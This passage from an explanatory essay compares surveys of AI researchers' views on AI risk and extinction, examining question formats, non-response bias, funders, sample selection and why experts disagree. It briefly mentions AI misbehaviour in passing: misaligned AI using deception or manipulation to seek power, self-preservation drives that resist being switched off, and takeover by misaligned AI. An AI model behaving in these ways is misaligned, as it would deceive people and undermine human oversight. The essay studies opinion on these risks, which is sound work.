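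Each participant rated the severity of risks only within their own areas of expertise, but everybody saw all 24 risks for a separate question about their greatest concerns. They could choose up to three that they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030, without putting them in order. Saeri and colleagues say that ranking all 24 would have been tiring and would have produced unreliable results near the bottom of the list. Five risks came out ahead:

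| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

"Loss of consensus reality" means that personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared picture of the world. If everyone had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each one. Just over a quarter chose the leading risk, only about twice that share. Saeri and colleagues rightly describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus".

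Misalignment is the risk closest to the control problem. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the study, defines it as AI that acts against ethical standards or human goals and may use manipulation or deception to seek power. Misalignment was not among the top five risks, so at most 21.6% of the panel chose it. In one respect this is a tougher test than UCL's, because specialists could choose misalignment even if it was only their second or third greatest concern.

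The choice of categories also affected this ranking. The panel's definition of dangerous capabilities includes self-proliferation and allows for harm caused by misaligned systems, so a person afraid of a superintelligence could reasonably have chosen that category and not misalignment. Between 21.6% and 43.2% of the panel chose at least one of the two, depending on how many chose both. For disinformation and loss of consensus reality, the range is 22.1% to 43.7%. Either pair might rank above weapons and cyberattacks, but neither could reach half of the panel.

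The five-year period also matters, because a specialist who expected superintelligence in 2035 would have had good reason to choose another risk. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says the researchers chose this period to keep participants from "speculating about distant futures". One participant, whose choices included fraud and the loss of a shared reality, said these risks were already happening and "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs".

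### Concern and severity within the Delphi study

The panel's severity ratings show that the risks people worry about most are not always the ones specialists consider most severe. For each risk, specialists spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and Saeri and colleagues calculated the average severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks that were prominent in their minds, or cared about things the severity scale did not measure. The two rankings also came from different people, because only specialists in overreliance rated its severity.

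How high misalignment ranks depends on the measure. Specialists gave it roughly a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no further steps to reduce the risks of AI, compared with 12.8% for AI inadvertently spreading false information. Yet false information was among the five risks with the highest average severity, and misalignment was not. Average severity also counts moderate harm, and false information presumably does a lot of it. A government that wanted to reduce everyday damage could therefore draw different priorities from the same ratings than one that wanted to avoid the worst outcomes.

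"Catastrophe" had a much lower threshold here than in the questions about extinction. It meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. MIT Sloan warns against adding the probabilities together, because one event could belong to several categories. A cyberattack by an AI system with the wrong goals could count under misalignment, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

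### Why naming one worry differs from rating many

Here are the three surveys side by side:

| | UCL survey | AI Impacts survey | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2023 | 2025 |
| People who answered | 3,718 | 1,345 | 272 |
| Task | Name one worry | Rate 11 scenarios | Choose up to three of 24 risks |
| Period | No limit | 30 years | 5 years |
| Leading answer | Malicious use, 10.6% | False information, 86% | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% |
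| AI with the wrong goals | Alignment and control, 4.0%; existential risk, 3.4% | Seventh and tenth by extreme concern | Outside the top five |

The UCL survey's percentages don't show how many researchers worry about each risk, because someone who names another concern first may still worry about it. In that survey, 8.8% of answers mentioned misinformation. When AI Impacts asked directly, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The surveys had different respondents, but this can't plausibly explain a gap of 77 percentage points. The UCL survey's 3.4% for existential risk therefore doesn't mean that the other 96.6% of researchers were unconcerned about extinction.

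The two methods can even rank groups in opposite orders. Suppose we survey two groups of 100 researchers. In Group A, everyone thinks loss of control deserves substantial concern, but 95 people worry more about something else, and their top worries are split equally among five other problems. In Group B, 20 people worry most about loss of control, while the other 80 think it is a fantasy, and their top worries are split equally among eight other problems.

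| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Say loss of control deserves substantial concern | 100 | 20 |
| Name loss of control as their greatest worry | 5 | 20 |
| Name each of the other problems | 19 | 10 |

If a pollster asked people for their single biggest worry, loss of control would come last in Group A and first in Group B. If the pollster asked for ratings instead, Group A would show five times as much concern about loss of control as Group B. Both results would be correct, because the first question measures how many people put loss of control above everything else, while the ratings measure how many take it seriously.

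AI researchers seem to fall between these two groups. More than 30% gave high ratings to each scenario about wrong goals, while at most 12% of answers to UCL's open question mentioned advanced AI or loss of control. Some researchers put the subject first, but more take it seriously and put something else ahead of it.

The single-choice question is the better test of whether researchers consider control the most urgent problem, because urgency involves a comparison. The UCL result is strong evidence that researchers do not agree that superintelligence is the most urgent harm from AI. The ratings are better evidence of whether they consider the problem important. It is a mistake to cite the 3% as evidence that researchers consider extinction unimportant, or to cite high ratings as evidence that it should come first.

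Answers to an open question also depend more on memory. Respondents have to think of a worry unaided, so topics in the news are more likely to come up. The UCL survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, during a British general election, and one published answer about misinformation mentions fake videos that influence "how to vote". A list reminds people of dangers they would not have thought of, but the survey's designers decide what goes on it. Hype and public misunderstanding of AI were both among UCL's seven most common codes, yet neither was among AI Impacts' eleven scenarios. Respondents could add their own scenario, but only 115 did.

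The UCL team used both formats on the same people, which provides a better comparison. Respondents could select as many harms as they wanted from a list taken from an Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Researchers most often chose disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) lists these among the concerns that researchers share with the public. In answers to the open question, misinformation was still common, but privacy had only 4.0%, security 1.2% and fraud 0.9%. Some worries about criminals were counted under malicious use, which would explain part of the drop for cybercrime. Many researchers seem to recognise privacy as a concern when they see it on a list, but few seem to consider it their greatest worry.

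These percentages show what researchers named as their greatest worry, but not how worried they were. In UCL's open question, a cheerful researcher's answer counted as much as a terrified one's. Most respondents were probably closer to cheerful, since 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks or were in balance with them, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. If the few people who named extinction were far more worried than those who named hype, the percentages would not show it. A survey could measure this by also asking people how serious they thought their greatest worry was.

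### How does AI compare with other global problems?

All three questions compared AI's harms with each other, so none shows how urgent researchers think AI is relative to climate change or pandemics.

Two of the surveys that Grace and colleagues discuss come a little closer to comparing AI with other global problems. Julian Michael's team used nuclear war to describe how bad an AI catastrophe might be, but did not ask language researchers whether AI or nuclear weapons deserved more attention. A researcher could think such a catastrophe was plausible and still consider nuclear war more pressing, because the weapons already exist.

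In 2022, Ezra Karger's team asked experts on different risks to humanity how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% among experts on AI, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally. The first two figures are close, and with samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance. The nuclear and biological experts evidently did not regard the danger from AI as negligible, even though they specialize in other threats.

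But these are still probabilities, not priorities. A survey could test priorities more directly by asking AI researchers to divide an imaginary budget of, say, $100 million among the control problem, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. They could not mark everything "extreme", as they could in AI Impacts' list, and a researcher who considered the control problem a close second could give it nearly as much money as their first choice.

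## Do the people who answer represent the field?

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey did not answer it. In 2024, 92% of those UCL invited did not start its survey. If researchers who worry about extinction were more or less willing than others to take part, the published percentages would misrepresent the field. Statisticians call this error non-response bias.

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) describes a third survey, of AI scientists at American institutions, run for a doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It is a helpful comparison because its funders have no obvious part in the dispute over extinction. All three survey teams took names from published papers and invited people by email.

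| | AI Impacts | UCL | Bao |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Authors at six leading AI venues in 2022 | Random sample of authors of AI papers on arXiv, 2020 to early 2024 | Corresponding authors of AI articles in the Web of Science database, 2010–2020 |
| Date | October 2023 | June–July 2024 | March–April 2022 |
| Invitations | 18,459 | 99,516 | 29,655 |
| Reward | $50 | None | None |
| Answers counted | 2,778 | 4,260 | 2,352 |
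| Answers per 100 invitations | 15.0 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Funders | Open Philanthropy; Survival and Flourishing Fund | Responsible AI UK; British research councils | Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation; Morgridge Institute for Research |

UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 5,318 finished it, or 5.3% of those invited. They analysed only the 4,260 completed surveys from people who had also clicked "yes" on a consent form. AI Impacts lists the exclusion of 20% of completed surveys as a weakness of UCL's method, but the consent rule presumably explains the exclusion, and a university team can't use answers without consent.

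Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

Bao's team sorted scientists by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, 21% were simply positive and 10% were sceptical. Among the American public, only 21% saw both high risks and high benefits. The survey had different funders and questions from the AI Impacts survey, but it also found a mixture of hope and worry among scientists. However, these general attitudes don't give a probability of extinction or a rank for the control problem.

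### How far could the missing answers move the results?

The size of the error depends on how many people did not answer and how much their views differ from those of the people who did.

Error = share who did not answer × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure)

In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If only 28% of the people who did not answer would have said the same, the figure for everyone invited would be 29.5%. The survey's figure would then be 8.5 percentage points too high, which is the 10-point gap between the two groups multiplied by 0.85, the share of invitees who did not answer.

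With UCL's response rate, the same ten-point gap would produce an error of 9.6 points. AI Impacts presents its higher rate as a reason to prefer its survey, but raising the rate from 4% to 15% reduces the error only slightly by itself. A payment helps more if it attracts people with no particular interest in the subject, because their answers may narrow the gap.

Without any assumption about the people who did not answer, the share of everyone invited who would have given a 10% chance could be anywhere from 5.7% to 90.7%. The low end assumes that none of them would have given that chance (0.15 × 38%), and the high end assumes that all of them would have (5.7% + 85%). The range is even wider for UCL's finding about existential risk. About 126 of the 99,516 people invited named it as their greatest worry, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96.4%.

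Neither end of these ranges is believable, but the ranges help show which claims depend on the missing answers. Around 1,000 respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Some serious AI researchers are therefore worried, whatever those who didn't respond think.

The claim that most researchers give such an outcome at least a 5% chance is much more fragile. Among respondents, 58% did so. If fewer than about 48.6% of non-respondents would have done the same, there would be no majority overall, so a gap of less than ten points between the two groups could overturn the claim.

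### What narrows the range?

To see which groups were underrepresented, Grace and colleagues compared public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

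These imbalances probably had little effect on the estimates of risk. The median answer to the direct questions about extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Karanam reports that the share who named existential risk in the UCL survey, 3%, did not vary between the two sectors. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the samples. If they were 7% of respondents and 10% of everyone invited, and were 20 points less likely than men to give a 10% chance of disaster, correcting the imbalance would lower the 38% by just 0.6 points.

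By contrast, a sample with a balanced share of people from Asia would have shown slightly more concern. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email. She told Scientific American that she had ignored her own invitation because she generally doesn't respond to strangers who ask her to do more work. The citation figures support her suspicion, but the senior researchers who did answer were not much less worried. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations and 56% of those with at least 10,000. The group that differed most was people with at least twenty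 years in their current field, at 48%.

However, this evidence doesn't show whether opinions about AI affected who took part, which is what matters. Most of the characteristics that the team checked had no significant association with people's answers, so having too few people from one group does little to distort the results. For the same reason, a sample could match the field perfectly on age, sex and employer and still contain too many worried people.

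As in 2016, AI Impacts tried to prevent this with a vague invitation that did not mention risk. But the invitation named some of the researchers and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could find out more. In 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations with different logos, including those of organisations known for work on AI risk, and each combination of logos got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. AI Impacts admits that this was not a careful experiment.

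Even when an invitation is vague, people can leave once they see the questions. Thomas Dietterich declined after reading them. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them had stayed and given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving it at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 49%. This is unlikely, because they could see only the first three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. People leaving after that point could have caused little bias, since 95% of those who answered anything reached the end.

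The best evidence that worried researchers were not heavily overrepresented comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. They are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey to warn people about a danger they had barely thought about.

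The mean and the share answering 10% or more may be less reliable than the median. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9%. If such people were also more likely to take part, they would have pushed up both figures. How much is unclear, because two tables in the journal paper conflict. In one, 71% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In the other, the median for people who had thought more is 5%, which would be impossible if 71% had answered above 10%.

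The answers of uninterested people also cannot make up for missing sceptics. People who have never considered extinction are not an obvious substitute for a researcher who thought hard about it, concluded that it is nonsense and refused to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link where they could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. Such refusals do happen, but twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common they are.

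AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to offer some people much more than $50. If a randomly chosen group were offered $500 each and 50% answered, their views could be compared with those of the $50 group. Similar answers at both response rates would be good evidence that the reluctant half of the field does not hold very different views.

The other two teams provide less evidence on this point. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that some self-selection is likely and that people interested in such questions may not be typical. Bao compared people who answered the first email with those who needed up to three reminders, assuming that late responders resemble people who never respond. Age, gender, job title and attention to the news did not differ significantly, although the late responders included more engineers and fewer social scientists. But even the late responders agreed to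 take part, so they may still differ from people who never responded.

### Does it matter who paid?

Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the 2023 AI Impacts survey, promotes effective altruism. This movement tries to use resources to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Some AI researchers told Scientific American that this connection might have influenced the questions. AI Impacts replies that money for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any funder. It adds that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 reducing bias and then add some to please the funder.

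UCL's team also had a point of view, and each team published a headline result that suited its outlook. The UCL team's funding came through a project called Public Voices in AI, and the team argues in its paper that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of "speculating on future potential risks". Karanam writes that the language of existential risk grew out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology".

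This is a reason to check the methods, but it doesn't show that either team distorted its results. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and published their questions and anonymised data, so critics can recalculate the figures. A funder's interests are more likely to affect which questions a team asks. AI Impacts asked every respondent twice about outcomes like extinction, while UCL didn't ask how likely extinction was. Even if both teams were honest, someone who read only one of the surveys would get an incomplete view of what researchers think.

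### Who counts as an expert?

Even if everyone answered, the results would depend on whom AI Impacts invited. It chose people who had published at leading venues, most of whom do technical research. Mitchell objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, where researchers publish work on harms such as discrimination. These researchers are presumably more worried about such harms than the average machine-learning researcher, but how much they would change the totals depends on their number.

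UCL's pool was broader, and Bao's was broader still in one respect, because a medical researcher could qualify with a single machine-learning article from 2011. About 19% of Bao's respondents worked in medical sciences, and 5% said their work was not related to AI. These people may know a lot about how hospitals use AI, but they have no special knowledge of whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

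The samples also differ geographically. UCL offered its survey only in English, and 25% of the respondents who named a country worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. In the AI Impacts survey, about 39% of those who forecast HLMI and gave the region of their first degree had studied in Asia. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one survey recorded where people work and the other where they studied. But if people who studied in Asia are more worried about extinction, as they were in the AI Impacts survey, a sample with fewer of them will tend to show less worry.

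A survey could also ask risk specialists. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 99% of the panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 46% claimed expertise in AI that pursues its own goals. Such specialists have probably thought about the subject more carefully than most conference authors. But people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, so high concern among them would be weak evidence about the field. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is an extreme case of such selection. Even before the event, its estimates of the risk were far above researchers' estimates.

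The staff of the leading AI companies are the hardest group to assess. They can examine the most capable systems before anyone else, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on those systems. Only nine members of the Delphi panel, or 4%, worked for such a company. Industry researchers were under-represented in the AI Impacts survey, whose "industry" category ranges from leading laboratories to car manufacturers. All three large surveys recruited people through their publications, so they miss employees whose work is kept secret. O'Donovan and colleagues expect it to become harder to hear from researchers as companies take over more of the field.

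Public statements can't fill this gap. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) identifies Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as the company's researcher who put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but his job is to study this danger, and his "we" doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree. To find out, an outside team would have to survey a random sample of technical staff from each leading company and guarantee anonymity, since an honest answer could embarrass an employer.

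### How old are the answers?

The publication dates make the surveys look more recent than they are. Grace and colleagues' journal paper appeared two years after their 2023 survey closed, and O'Donovan and colleagues' paper about twenty months after theirs. An October 2025 article by Bao and two co-authors uses answers that scientists gave in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

By December 2026, the AI Impacts answers were more than three years old and the UCL answers almost two and a half. Both surveys, and the smaller one that AI Impacts ran in 2024, closed before most of AI's recent advances in mathematics.

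The field's membership has also changed. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years. Many of today's researchers must have been students or in other fields in 2023, so they could not have been invited. Even if every original respondent still held the same views, the old percentages might not describe current researchers.

Some answers probably go out of date faster than others. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved much earlier, while the median chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change. The 2023 forecast of arrival dates is therefore a poor guide to what researchers expect now. The estimate of catastrophe has been more stable, but it has not yet been tested over three years of progress as fast as the last three.

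## Why do AI researchers disagree?

AI researchers know that their field is divided. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Grace and colleagues report that 46% answered "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe ranged from zero to well over 25%. Low response rates can't explain that spread, because all the estimates came from people who responded.

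Sceptics may not know the arguments that AI is dangerous. Alternatively, people who already fear AI may be the ones who choose to study its dangers, so those who know the arguments would be more worried even if the arguments had persuaded nobody. Or the two sides may be thinking of different kinds of AI.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Severin Field tested the first explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. The invitations also went to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the project. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety:

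| Term | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to control and evaluate AI that is more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 21% | 63% |
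| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and an unknown share of the remaining 63% had at least heard the term. Field therefore makes a mistake in the abstract by writing that only 21% "had heard of" it.

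People who knew the terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting statistically for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises, but a correlation this weak can't support much of that claim.

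A few safety researchers may also account for part of the link. There were evidently seven of them, since their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh. Their average for the statement about turning AI off was 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, too low for any of them to have agreed. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and 15% of that group agreed with the statement. If the group included all seven safety researchers, about one in five of the others agreed, which is closer to the 41% among people who didn't know the term.

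Someone may also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimisation", the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data. Most machine learning works this way, so many of these people must apply the principle without recognising the term. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to the meaning of "instrumental convergence", a term that fewer than half as many knew well. The most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could reverse Field's explanation and attribute fear of AI to ignorance of how it works.

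Field also ran a small experiment to test whether learning the arguments makes people worry, which a correlation can't show. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four passages to read. Three were Stuart Russell's account of his concerns about alignment, an older warning about technology in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic forecast of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

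Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. The passages were assigned at random, so a clear difference between the groups would have been good evidence of cause. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading for five minutes is also very different from studying a subject for months. Some readers understood the argument well enough to criticize it. One objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph, and another said the text offered drama instead of evidence.

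In the much larger AI Impacts survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little about them. Field would predict a difference in this direction, but it is only four percentage points. The middle half of all answers to one of the questions about this risk spanned 19 points, so researchers who have thought equally hard about the subject must still disagree widely.

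The two groups' answers to the general question about HLMI are less useful because the journal paper's two tables conflict. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but in the other, that group's median is 5%. The tables also conflict on extremely good outcomes for both groups.

The table with the 71% also fits badly with the rest of the survey. It implies that about 1,000 people in the two groups gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave it 10% or more. That leaves at most about 30 of the 970 or so people in neither group, or 3%. These people had presumably thought a moderate amount about the subject, so it isn't believable that their share would be so far below both the 34% for those who had thought little and the 71% for those who had thought a lot. The other table,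 which shows no difference between the groups on extremely bad outcomes, may be right, but nobody should rely on either until someone recalculates them from the survey's published data. If the error lies in how the team sorted people into groups, it could affect the 9% and 5% as well.

### Do worried people choose to study the risk?

Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about AI risk because it already concerns them. If so, researchers who have studied the risk could be much more worried than those who haven't, even if studying it changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers fear AI before they know much about the arguments. Half of those 100 go on to study the risk, as do 45 of the other 900, and everyone keeps their original opinion. Then 50 of the 95 researchers who studied the risk fear AI, compared with 50 of the 905 who didn't.

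| | Studied the risk | Did not study it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear AI | 50 | 50 |
| Do not fear AI | 45 | 855 |
| Share who fear AI | 53% | 6% |

A survey of these people would find fear almost ten times as common among those who had studied the risk. The arguments had persuaded nobody, but someone who saw only the last row might conclude that they were extremely persuasive.

A survey from February 2026 shows how much opinion in a selected group can differ from opinion in the field. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. The two surveys'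 results aren't strictly comparable, because the summit's question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war.

Critics objected that the survey presented its respondents as the field's leaders and key thinkers. One said the organisers had invited people partly for belonging to a particular circle, encouraged them to read memos by its prominent members, and then polled them. This critic guessed that the circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another pointed out that people who expect AGI to be very distant have less reason to become safety leaders, and that those who worry mainly about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. The organisers had themselves warned that attendees had probably already decided that the risks were worth devoting their careers to.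 In reply, they accepted that the summit selected for concern about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

The critics are right that the 25% figure is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. But the attendees disagreed even though they were a selected group. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the highest was 95%. Their opinions differed even more on where extra effort should go. Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted the community to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. The average answer leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger closest to the control problem. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. The question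 covered only changes from current levels, so someone who thought misaligned AI was the greatest danger could still have answered "less" if they believed it already received enough attention. Even so, the attendees did not agree that the control problem most needed extra resources.

Differences between employers suggest that selection also occurs within the safety community. In an earlier survey of 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, five said they worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about superintelligence. They gave an average probability of about 80% that AI systems failing to do what people intended would drastically reduce the value of the future. The average among respondents who named other employers was 28%. Perhaps pessimists apply to work at the institute, or perhaps its staff persuade one another after they arrive.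 To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to survey people before they took the job and again a few years later.

### Do they picture the same machine?

Field checked which of the respondents' answers tended to go together and found two clusters of beliefs. In the first, AI is a controllable tool with no goals of its own, people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own, and researchers ought to worry about it.

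This method doesn't show that researchers belong to two camps. Tall people tend to weigh more than short people, but that doesn't divide humanity into two types. Many respondents also mixed the two sets of beliefs. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These views are compatible because a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated.

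The clusters are more useful as a clue that people have different systems in mind. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another complained that people assume the warnings are only about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Both could be right if the first was thinking of chatbots and the second of some later system. The seven safety researchers were also more inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI. Their average agreement was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.40 among academics and 2.29 among engineers in industry.

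Field connects this divide to the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach and a philosophy approach. People who take the engineering approach start from the faults of existing systems and ask which are likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach start from the most advanced systems imaginable and are willing to use thought experiments about things no current machine could do. Two researchers could know the same facts and arguments but trust different kinds of reasoning. That might explain why a short passage changed few minds, though Field's survey didn't measure which approach people preferred.

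The UCL survey has better numbers on what people expect AI to become. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI was inevitable, and 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. They then compared the greatest worries named by respondents who thought AGI was inevitable with those named by respondents who didn't.

| Greatest worry | Believe AGI is inevitable | Do not believe it |
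|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

The first two rows make sense, since someone who thinks AGI may never exist has little reason to fear losing control of it and good reason to be annoyed by companies that promise it. But doubts about AGI can't be the main reason so few researchers put extinction first. Even if every researcher believed in AGI and answered as the believers did, only 5% would name existential risk or alignment.

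O'Donovan and colleagues warn that their test shows a difference between the groups but not its cause. Belief in AGI might lead to fear of extinction, or a frightening account of extinction might make AGI seem more likely. Some other trait could also lie behind both. The third row is a hint of this, because people can worry about privacy without having any opinion about AGI. Believers were also much more likely than others to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very powerful machines seems to raise people's hopes as well as their fears. Because the survey didn't define AGI, believers and non-believers may have been thinking of different machines.

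### Does discussion bring agreement?

If people disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer together. Ezra Karger's team tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in the summer of 2022. The participants included 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 specialists in existential risk generally. According to the entry *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* in You On AI Field Guide, an online reference work, the organisers wanted to find out whether engaging with the strongest opposing arguments would make participants' forecasts converge.

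A large gap remained on AI. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, though the small samples make the exact ratio uncertain. Individual answers differed far more than the medians did. The middle 90% ran from less than one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

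Participants in the tournament argued at length about AI risk and still disagreed. The gap might have been wider without the discussion, but everyone took part in it, so there was no comparison group to show how much difference it made. Much of the evidence concerns a gap between AI experts and superforecasters, who are outsiders with good forecasting records, so it is only indirect evidence about why AI researchers disagree among themselves. Superforecasters know less about AI but have more practice with small probabilities, and the wording experiment by Karger's team suggests that such practice could matter a great deal.

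It is hard to say which group to trust more. According to the You On AI Field Guide, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated short-term AI progress. The superforecasters had given an average chance of only 9.7% to test results that AI systems went on to achieve. This is a reason to rely less on their general record when judging their forecasts about AI. It doesn't show that their 0.38% estimate is too low, since someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

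In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive debate. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, choosing them because they disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants were experts on AI or other existential risks, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives median probabilities of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

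The two groups spent many hours reading and discussing the subject, and neither moved much towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that their disagreement couldn't be due to a lack of information or contact with opposing views, because the project had supplied plenty of both. That is a fair conclusion about these 22 people, but the institute had picked them because they disagreed strongly, so they were probably among the hardest to persuade. A researcher who has barely thought about extinction might be much easier to persuade, in either direction. The journal version of the study is Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

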